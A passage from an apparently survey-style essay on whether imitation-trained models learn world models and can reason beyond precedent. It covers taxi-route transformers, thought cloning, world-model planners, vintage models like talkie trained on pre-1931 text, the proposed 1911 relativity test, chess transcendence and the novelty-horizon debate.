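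The most discouraging results come from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a start, a destination and a series of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random routes. All of them gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

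Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct a street map from a model's directions. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional mistakes alone couldn't have caused this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Detours caused more practical trouble. The researchers sometimes forced the taxi to take the legal turn that the model rated least likely. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, and 51% of its routes were still valid when the chance was 75%.

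A model can almost always predict a legal next step without having learned much about the world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

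Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since shown that the random-walk model contains a good map after all. They found a pattern of activations for each intersection and could read the taxi's position from these patterns. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with another intersection's, the model's next turn was nearly always correct for the new position. They also found a representation of the destination's direction. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

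The model's errors mostly came from losing track of where the taxi was. The patterns for more than 4,000 intersections overlap because they share a small part of the network's activations. Deep into a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens. The model may then misplace the taxi on an otherwise correct map and choose a turn that is legal at some other intersection. Training included almost no such rides. Its trips usually began about nine moves from their destination, compared with a median of 32 in the test used for Vafa and colleagues' map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position, the success rate on detours rose from 63% to 72%, so losing track of the taxi explains only part of the difficulty.

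They didn't find a good map in the models that had learned from efficient drivers:

| Routes in training | Intersections the probe could reliably identify | Streets recovered | Success on detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The random-walk model had more training data than either of the others, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in Othello. Vafa and colleagues forced detours on the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the network trained on championship games failed immediately, though the championship network also had less training data.

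Imitation learning usually uses demonstrations from the best experts available, but these can leave out much of the environment. A model can accurately predict a driver who always takes the shortest route without learning where most other streets lead. Random walks cover the city, although they aren't expert behaviour. Human text probably falls somewhere in between, since people write about their mistakes as well as their successes.

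Beckmann and colleagues also found a single direction in the random-walk model's activations that controls how directly the model heads for its destination. They could make the model follow something close to the shortest route by adjusting its activations along this direction, although it was trained on wandering paths. The model had learned enough to navigate well, but training it to imitate those paths had not rewarded doing so.

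Changing the training objective can improve the map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues found in their comparison that this raised the share of streets they could recover from 82% to 95%, but raised success on detours by only one percentage point.

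### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The agent only has to come within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on goals that may take several steps.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose we want to know how often a strap slips. We ask the agent to use the strap 100 times and let it choose between two goals, either that the strap slips at most 20 times or that it slips more than 20 times. The agent has to commit to one with its first action. A capable agent will choose whichever is more likely, so its choice reveals something about what it expects. We then raise the threshold from 20 and repeat the test. If the agent changes its choice at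 around 30, it is acting as though the strap slips about 30% of the time. Similar tests for every action in every situation would give us a complete model, and the estimates get more precise if the agent can handle longer series of attempts.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, that the number of possible situations is finite, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. The last assumption excludes irreparable mistakes, such as breaking the woman's back. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct a model, since the proof needs only goals with two alternatives, like those in the strap example.

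The theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at many goals, and imitation may not produce such an agent. The taxi models trained on shortest routes could reach almost any address as long as nobody interfered, but that is a narrow set of goals, and they failed when the task changed slightly. Their failure is consistent with the theorem, because a system without a good model of its environment must fail at some goals. To use the theorem to argue for imitation, we would first have to show that imitators can reach goals nobody demonstrated, which is the point in dispute.

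Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent imagines anything, because a table listing the right action for every goal in every situation would also contain the required information. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a plain policy can count as containing one. The experiments on Othello and chess are more informative about simulation because the researchers changed the internal representation and saw the behaviour change with it.

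### Paying for a narrator's thoughts

If actions alone are a poor guide to the thinking behind them, one remedy is to record the thinking too. MIRI tried this with the Visible Thoughts Project, which it opened to the public in 2021 after slow progress in private. MIRI asked for stories in the style of AI Dungeon, with the narrator's thoughts written before each piece of story text. The main aim was to make language models easier to understand, but Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, thought training on such stories might also make the models' own stories more consistent.

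In MIRI's sample story, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout and asks a roommate, Lior, what it was. The narrator writes in the notes that the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has just met a zombie, and that Lior will recognise the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to set something on fire. Lior then says he hopes the academy isn't about to burn down.

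MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for the next hundred. A full story would have about 1,000 steps, each with roughly 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of narration, and would take a skilled writer about two months. The proposed training was pure imitation. A model would learn to predict the narrator's next thought from everything written so far, then the narration from the thought, both with log loss. If people didn't like where a story was going, they could edit the thoughts to get a different story.

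The project never reached that scale. In March 2023, MIRI replaced the prizes with a rate of $10 per step, which halved the pay for a story of 1,000 steps. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project on May 31, 2024. The one-sentence closing notice doesn't mention any experiment.

### Cloning thoughts

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) tested a similar idea with much less effort by having a program supply the thoughts. Their agent explores a simulated maze of nine rooms, seeing only what is in front of it, and carries out written missions such as putting a ball next to a box. A hand-coded solver provided a million demonstrations, and they translated its internal state at each step into a short phrase, such as "open red door to explore".

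One part of the agent learns to write the next thought, and another learns to act on it. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_u\left(z_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_{1:t-1}\right)+\log\pi_l\left(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_t\right)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the mission and $o_t$, $z_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent sees, thinks and does at step $t$. The policies $\pi_u$ and $\pi_l$ produce the thoughts and the actions, and $\alpha$ sets how much the thoughts count. This is the log loss of behaviour cloning with an added term for the thoughts.

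The agent learned faster than an ordinary behaviour cloner and performed better by the end of training. When Hu and Clune trained an agent of almost the same design without the term for thoughts, it did worse, so the size of the network doesn't explain the improvement. They also tested missions that were longer or more complicated than nearly all those in training. The advantage of learning from thoughts grew as missions got further from the training range. When the solver supplied the thoughts during the test, the agent completed a median of 96% of the tasks in even the hardest missions, which suggests that it could act well on good thoughts and that its main weakness was in generating them.

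Hu and Clune could see from the thoughts of an early version of the agent that it kept switching between wrong plans without trying anything new. During training, the agent had always received the solver's perfect thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually making the agent act on its own thoughts during training.

This is the best evidence here that imitating an expert's thinking helps in unfamiliar situations, but it has two important limits. All the missions combined the same four kinds of task, so the agent never needed a concept it lacked. And the solver's thoughts determined its actions, whereas a person's commentary may leave out the step that mattered or give a reason they thought of afterwards.

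Most recordings of people at work have no commentary. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) addresses this with MIMIC, a system that uses an image-understanding model to generate descriptions of what the performer in each recording might have been thinking. Another network learns to produce similar "inner speech" from the agent's recent behaviour, and the cloned policy uses it to choose actions. Success rose from 66% to 80% in a task where a robot has to line up a box, and from 49% to 61% in one where it has to stack two boxes. In one kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, MIMIC scored 152 with a simulated human partner, compared with 116 for ordinary cloning.

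The two robot results come from the settings with the highest success rates, so they may somewhat overstate typical performance. In the box-alignment task, a policy that received random numbers in place of inner speech also did better than ordinary cloning, though not as well as MIMIC, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on what the words mean. The robots performed the same tasks as in their demonstrations, so the experiment is better evidence about copying varied human behaviour than about making new plans.

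A system can also learn to write plans without learning to follow them. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a large language model play 1,024 games of Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, and write a plan every few steps. They then trained one copy of a smaller model on these games and another on the same actions with the plans removed. The copy trained with the plans got further in the game. The researchers suggest that a plan explains the actions that follow it, which makes the actions easier to predict.

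But people could reliably steer this model by writing plans for it only after it had also been trained with reinforcement learning. With human plans, it then collected diamonds, the hardest goal in the game, which it never did by itself. Demonstrations were still necessary, because a model that had seen none did worse when it tried to plan during reinforcement learning than when it acted without planning.

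Hu and Clune's agent, by contrast, followed the solver's thoughts very well after imitation alone. The most likely reason is that those thoughts were short, came at every step, and had the same form as the ones in its training data. In Crafter, people described in their own words things they wanted done over many steps. Giving an imitator a correct plan for an unprecedented rescue would be more like the Crafter case.

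### Adding a world model

Engineers can give an imitator a separate program that predicts the results of actions, instead of hoping that the imitator will learn to do this itself. Wei Dai suggested something like this for Cohen's household of human imitations. In ForesightIL, a robot system described in *Latent World Models Enhance Imitation Learning with Foresight*, a cloned policy proposes several sequences of actions, a world model predicts where each would lead, and the robot carries out the one that looks best for the goal. This improved performance by 29% across three simulated and two real tasks. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (2025) reports that a similar combination also beat cloning alone.

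This closely resembles what the commander did at the overpass, but the robot can choose only from what its cloned policy proposes. If the policy gives the ladder belt a probability of 1%, a hundred independent proposals will include it about 63% of the time. A perfect world model won't help if the policy would never propose the belt.

The world model also needs examples of failure. If its training data contains only successful rescues, it may predict that the harness will succeed too. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) therefore trains its world model on the robot's failed attempts as well as its successes and the original demonstrations. This makes the model's predictions more useful, but the robot has to make those failed attempts first.

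*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that carry out tasks in text, such as finding and heating an object in a simulated house. The world model is also a language model. It learns to predict the situation that follows each action by training with log loss on expert demonstrations and an agent's own attempts. At each step the agent decides how far ahead to imagine, looks at the predicted results, and then acts.

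Imagine-then-Plan succeeded on 41% of the household tasks when it used the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent without further training, compared with 19% for a standard method that reasons before each action. Plain cloning of expert demonstrations reached 71%. The full version of Imagine-then-Plan, which adds reinforcement learning, reached 89%, but without the reinforcement learning it got 71%, almost the same as plain cloning. So for an agent that had already learned from good demonstrations, imagined futures were of little use until it had also learned by trial and reward when to rely on them.

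Imagining further ahead wasn't always better either. The world model's errors compounded with each step. When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of steps, success on the household tasks was highest at three.

Whether such a system still counts as an imitator depends on how it chooses actions. An imitator can include a world model, since the model learns by prediction from records of what happened, much as the cloned policy does. But ForesightIL picks the proposal that best serves a goal, even if the expert would have picked another, and the reinforcement-trained version of Imagine-then-Plan has also learned from reward. It seems fairest to call ForesightIL a planner whose proposals come from an imitator. Its success is evidence that cloned policies can generate useful proposals, but not that they can evaluate them.

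This choice also weakens the argument that an imitator is safe because it does only what a person would do. Picking the best of a hundred proposals can make a plan up to a hundred times more likely than it was under the cloned policy. That plan could be the harness if the world model contains no information about backs.

The boundary is less clear for language models, because one model can both propose an action and predict its result. If a model learned to do both solely by predicting transcripts of people thinking aloud, it is still an imitator, even if it tests a plan in writing before choosing it.

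## Tests in which the precedent was withheld

A language model might consider the harness in writing, reject it and choose the ladder belt, and still be repeating a rescue report from its training data. Ordinary benchmarks can't rule this out. Developers train models on trillions of tokens of web text and rarely publish what they used, and a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase. A high score on a supposedly new problem may therefore reflect reasoning, memory, or both.

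Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, disguise landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask models to rediscover the solutions. This prevents a model from looking up an answer by its name, but the model may still recognise the structure of a famous problem. Researchers can also ask a model to pretend it has never heard of later events, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the question is only causally connected to it.

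A safer method is to train a new model on text too old to contain the answer. Models trained this way are called vintage models. The method is close to Byrnes's experiment with the missing linear algebra, except that researchers exclude text by date rather than by subject.

### Python for a reader from 1930

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design on the same number of tokens from the web (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*).

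Python did not exist in 1930, and the closest thing in print was probably Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on a calculating engine that Charles Babbage never finished. Levine and colleagues put a few working Python functions in the prompt, followed by the beginning of a new one, and let the model complete it. They gave each model 100 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt worked.

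The modern models did much better. Levine and colleagues' chart of the scores only goes up to 25%, so even the modern models seem to have solved only a minority of the problems. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program already in the prompt.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that disguises a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the function that recovers the message. If we number the letters from 0 to 25, the two functions are

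$$e(x) = (x+5) \bmod 26, \qquad d(x) = (x-5) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so that the alphabet wraps round from z to a. talkie copied the first function and changed the plus sign to a minus, which is correct.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but talkie could also have made the change by chance. A model that copies the example and changes that sign in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. The answer also depends on a feature of Python that talkie couldn't have known about. To decode the letter a, the program has to find the remainder of −5 divided by 26. Python gives 21, which stands for v, the correct letter. Several other languages give −5, so the same edit would fail in them.

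Old books also explain how to undo a shifted alphabet, so the idea was probably familiar to talkie even though the notation was new. The example is therefore a new combination of a familiar operation and unfamiliar symbols. Talkie still succeeded in a language with no precedent in its training text, which is somewhat surprising if the sceptical view is right. The result doesn't suggest that talkie could have invented programming.

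A later experiment supplied the precedent, so it tests how quickly an imitator can learn an unfamiliar skill from examples rather than what it does without them. *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version of talkie with further training on 100,000 records of software repair. In five runs on 446 real repair tasks, it solved an average of 20 per run, or 4.5%. Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* reports 5.75% for the modern twin after training on the same kind of records, which would be about six more tasks per run. The twin's earlier training on web text, including code, seems to have given it only a small advantage once both models had so many demonstrations. Both scores are low, though, and a harder or easier set of tasks might have separated the models more.

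### Facts that slip through

Keeping later information out of a collection of old texts is difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the documents for anachronisms, but a library may record the wrong date for a book, and a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one.

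Training a model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first training examples for talkie from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of talkie produced answers in the style of listicles.

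Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text published between 1700 and 1913, and built its token vocabulary from that text. When they trained the model to answer questions, each answer could contain only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model wrote some of the questions, so this method doesn't completely exclude modern influence.

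To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were under each model. Under vintage models, events after the cutoff were more improbable, while under a modern model improbability was about the same throughout. Under talkie, improbability also rises after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. These averages show that the filters removed most of the later text, but they can't rule out that a page about one particular discovery got through, and one page might be enough to reveal that discovery to the model.

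Leakage is less of a concern for the Python test than for a test about history or physics. A modern editor might mention the United Nations in a footnote to an old book on diplomacy, but is unlikely to include a Python program. The programs talkie wrote were also so simple that there is little reason to suspect they came from leaked text.

### Old ideas for new things

Vintage models also show directly what an imitator does when it lacks a concept. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained a model of the same name on Victorian text from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They value such answers as a way to study how Victorians understood the world. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that explained, in flawless grammar, the internet in the language of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas,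 and Bitcoin through ancient rules for ritual jade.

No reader from 1875 could have worked out what a modern computer is from the word alone, so the wrong answers aren't a failure of reasoning. But a sensible reader would have asked what the word meant or admitted to not knowing. These models answered fluently anyway, as the imaginary fire chief from 1890 might if told the fire was at a "reactor". One plausible reason is that they imitate old books. People rarely publish essays on subjects they have never heard of, so those books contain many explanations and few admissions that the writer doesn't know what the topic is.

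A fairer test would describe the new phenomenon and ask the model what follows from it. For the reactor fire, the tester would tell the model that crews who had touched nothing were falling sick, then check whether its plan keeps them off the roof. The attempts to make a vintage model rediscover modern physics are closer to this design.

### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*).

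The closest attempt so far uses an even earlier cutoff. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called GPT-1900 or Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and looked for signs of quantum theory and relativity. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets. Hla also gave the model a thought experiment about an elevator. Someone in a closed elevator can't tell whether their weight comes from gravity or from the elevator accelerating upwards, and this idea led Einstein towards general relativity.

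Zhang reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to the right idea, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers failed. It usually imitated the style of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. A reader who knows about photons will also notice the one sentence that resembles them. For the suggestion to count as a discovery, the model would have to prefer it to its many other explanations and work out something testable from it.

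The failure is less informative than it seems, because the model also did poorly on far easier tasks. Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on two sets of school science questions. Nearly all the questions had four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text used | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.22 | 30.3% | 22.0% |
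| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of them would have baffled any reader from 1900, but the model also struggled with school science, so it was unlikely to produce relativity. Its failure to do so is weak evidence about whether models trained to imitate humans can come up with new ideas.

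A strong vintage model is hard to build because old text is scarce. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens and trained on them about two and a half times over, whereas developers of modern models often have more than ten trillion. Much of the old text also contains errors because software had to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. More accurate modern software sometimes inserted modern facts, which is a worse fault in a vintage model's training data.

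Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reported that they planned to produce a GPT-3-level model by the summer of 2026. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. A vintage model at GPT-3's level would be a big improvement, but GPT-3 itself made the mistake of having Sally wave without arms. Moving the cutoff from 1930 back to 1911 would also leave less text for training.

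So if a vintage model trained on text up to 1911 made no progress towards relativity, that would tell us little unless it was already good at the physics of 1911. The best control would be a model of the same size trained on modern text, with both tested on ordinary physics problems they had the means to solve. If the vintage model did as well as the modern one on those problems but still made no progress towards relativity, the failure would be much harder to blame on scanning errors.

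A pass would be more impressive, but what it showed would depend on how much help the model got. If researchers sampled a million answers and a physicist picked the best, that choice would contribute up to 20 bits by Wentworth's measure. A prompt that mentions elevators and then asks about curved space gives away more. The researchers would also have to rule out leaks, which talkie's knowledge of the United Nations suggests is difficult.

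Even a clean pass might not require the model to supply a missing concept. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and a prediction that gravity bends light. Astronomers had known for about 50 years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein still had to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations. Combining these ideas was extremely hard, but most of them were already in print. Many were in German, however, so a collection of English text such as talkie's would lack much of the best material.

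### Could a language model make the leap?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects the test to reveal a limitation that larger models won't overcome. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy argues that general relativity needed abduction because there was too little data for induction, and deduction can't supply its own axioms. In Zahavy's view, a language model might prove the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of proposing those assumptions.

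Zahavy says the difficult step is turning a simulation into formal axioms. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe the same kind of step in people, who imagine tilting a glass and end up with a rule they can state. Zahavy therefore recommends giving models a physically consistent world model that includes more than text. That may well help, but Einstein's example alone doesn't show that text is insufficient. Scientists write down their thought experiments, so a language model has examples of people moving from an imagined scene to a principle. Whether it learns to do this for a new scene is still an empirical question.

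An experiment with orbits shows why good predictions alone wouldn't settle the question. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity in what it had learned. According to 张, the model had found a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. The same law held in every system and the data was plentiful, so the law should have been easier to infer. The Manhattan taxi models had a similar fault, in that their directions were much better than their maps.

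These models weren't trained on scientists' reasoning, so their failure doesn't rule out learning that reasoning from text. But it does mean that if a vintage model correctly predicted a planet's position, for example, that would be poor evidence that it had discovered relativity. The researchers would need to ask the model for the law and test that law on a system the model had never seen.

### Outplaying the demonstrators

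Games allow a cleaner test in one respect, because researchers know exactly which positions the training data contains. In 2024, a DeepMind group trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without searching through future moves. Stockfish, a strong conventional engine, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

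The chess model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other chess programs, its rating was only about 2300. When it was clearly winning, it sometimes kept playing equally good moves without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its top moves in those cases.

Chess games soon reach positions nobody has played before, so the network couldn't have played this well by memorising. Like the Othello network, it learned something that applies to unrecorded positions. But each new position had the same pieces, rules and goal as the old ones, and the network was trained on judgements that Stockfish had already produced by searching. It learned to approximate those judgements in a single pass, but it stayed weaker than Stockfish and wasn't tested on a different game.

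In the same year, another group reported that an imitator could beat everyone it had learned from. They trained a chess transformer to predict the moves of human players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. They call this transcendence. It worked only when they changed how the model chose its moves, by lowering a setting called the temperature. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the model's original probability for move $a$ in position $s$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

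$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all legal moves $b$. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the model nearly always plays the move it considers most likely.

Suppose that 35% of weak players find the best move in some position and the rest spread their choices over many bad moves, with no more than 15% choosing any one of them. A good imitator of these players at temperature 1 plays the best move 35% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it plays the best move more than 4,000 times as often as the most popular mistake. The mistakes cancel out, as they do in a vote, because different players make different ones.

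The result depends on the players' moves being varied. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't do much better than they did, and the researchers suggest this was because those players' moves were less diverse. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, lowering the temperature enough makes the model fall into it every time.

So an imitator that outplays its demonstrators may still fail when it meets something new. The voting effect removes mistakes from moves that people already make, and it works best when the right choice is already the most common one. At the overpass, most commanders might have asked for the harness out of habit. An imitator at low temperature would then almost always order the harness, even if one commander in ten would have stopped to imagine the rescue. Outplaying weak players shows that an imitator can exceed the average quality of its data, which matters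 for ordinary work, but it is little evidence that an imitator can make sensible plans without precedent.

### One change at a time

Unlike the two chess studies, the MAGICAL benchmark, which Sam Toyer and colleagues published in 2020, changes the task itself, one feature at a time. A small robot with a gripper moves coloured shapes around a flat arena seen from above. The demonstrations show a task in one setting. The tests then change the positions, colours, shapes or number of the objects, or how the robot and the objects move, and a final version changes everything together.

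In one task the robot has to push every block that matches a coloured region into that region. If the region is always red in the demonstrations, the robot could learn either "push the matching blocks" or "push the red blocks", and it would behave the same way under both rules. Its behaviour would differ only when the region was another colour, such as blue. By changing the colour and nothing else, the researchers can see which rule the robot has learned, which a single score on a completely new task would not show.

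Toyer and colleagues found that existing imitation methods overfitted badly to the setting of the demonstrations. Standard remedies, such as training on altered copies of the images, made the robot less sensitive to small changes in what it saw, but were not enough when the new setting required substantially different behaviour. This gives the sceptics some support, but the networks were small and were trained on few demonstrations of a few tasks. A person shown the red region would probably guess the right rule because they had sorted things by colour before. The networks had no such experience, so their failures could come from ambiguous demonstrations as easily as from imitation itself.

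Later robot systems have many more past examples to draw on. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a system tested in real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, cleared up bedrooms and made beds, tasks that could take 10 to 15 minutes. The system writes itself a short instruction, such as to pick up a plate, then produces a sequence of movements to carry it out. It learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

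Its training included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes. More than 97% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and images and text from the web. Performance in new homes rose as the researchers added more training homes. With about 100, the system did roughly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. Removing the web data made it worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object.

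The contrast with MAGICAL suggests that variety in the demonstrations matters a great deal. A system that has seen 100 kitchens has learned that the colour of the cupboards doesn't decide where the plates go. But π0.5 had demonstrations of the same kinds of task, and a new kitchen is just a new arrangement of sinks, plates and cupboards. The result is therefore good evidence only about the simplest kind of new combination.

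A harder version would keep every demonstration of a task out of the training data, including web videos and instructions, and then describe the goal. In the overpass example, the robot might learn about belts, straps and lifting from unrelated work but never see a belt used in a rescue. It would be hard to verify that every demonstration had been excluded, because the web has examples of people doing almost anything with almost any object.

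### Does zero frequency mean zero ability?

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models must fail such tests. They place a task beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain, or information from after the training data ends. They conclude that language models can't generate valid scientific data beyond this horizon, whatever the prompt.

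The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. If the only feature of a rescue were the height of the drop, and the records covered drops from 5 to 20 metres, the hull would be that range, and a drop of 25 metres would be outside it. A network's answer for 25 metres would depend on the rule it had learned from the records, and it could still be right if it had learned how a rope stretches.

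The hull also becomes a very poor measure of novelty when a situation has many features. Suppose there are $n$ recorded rescues and $d$ independent features. For each feature, a new rescue has a chance of $2/(n+1)$ of being higher or lower than everything on record, so the chance that it stays within the recorded range on every feature is

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{d}$$

With 1,000 rescues and 1,000 features, the chance that a new case falls within every feature's recorded range is about 13%. The chance that it falls within the hull is smaller still, because a case can be within every range without being a weighted average of the recorded cases. In 2021, Yann LeCun and two colleagues argued on similar grounds that nearly every new case in high-dimensional data lies outside the hull. Image classifiers regularly handle such cases, so being outside the hull doesn't by itself imply failure.

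How often something appears in the training data doesn't set a limit on what a model can do, either. There are roughly 80 billion billion ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add, far more than any training set could include, yet modern models can add pairs that appear in no document. The Othello network handled games that began with a move excluded from its training data. talkie wrote a few lines of working Python, a subject absent from its training data.

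A language model normally gives every possible token some probability in every context, and log loss doesn't determine how much in situations outside the training data. The model might therefore give an unprecedented plan a probability of one in a billion or nine in ten, depending on what it has learned from other cases.

To support their claim, Kimuya and colleagues measured a short circuit protected by diodes, then had a language model write scripts that generate data for the same circuit, once with only the basic settings and once with the full procedure. The scripts' voltage, current and resistance fitted Ohm's law almost perfectly, with an average error about a hundred trillion times smaller than in the real measurements. That happens if a script calculates one quantity from the other two instead of simulating a separate, noisy measurement of each. When the model had the full procedure,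 its data stayed below 0.3 volts, a range in which the circuit behaves more simply than it did in the experiment.

These are real mistakes, and the method could help catch fabricated data, but they don't establish the horizon. The experiment covers only one circuit. A fair comparison would have a physicist invent the readings from the same description, without touching the equipment, and the physicist might also get the noise wrong. The model's failure to improve when given the full procedure is slightly stronger evidence, but it could reflect poor use of the instructions, as many of the failures on *CL-bench* did, rather than a boundary that no language model can cross.

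The third condition is partly true. A person in 1930 could not have worked out who would win the 1936 election, because the answer depended on events that had not happened yet. Thinking can't reveal the exact noise of a particular sensor either. If a fact has left no trace in the data or the prompt, and doesn't follow from anything that has, an imitator can only guess. But a plan like the ladder belt can be new even though all its parts are familiar.

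Kimuya and colleagues make their claim about language models in general, so it should also hold for the most capable ones. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress, because the system introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. Mullainathan adds that it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Nobody had written this disproof before, which is hard to reconcile with the novelty horizon unless any success counts as proof that the task lay inside it. The result is much weaker evidence about what imitation alone can achieve, since the leading models also learn by reinforcement, and mathematics offers unusually clear rewards.

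## How much reinforcement learning adds to imitation

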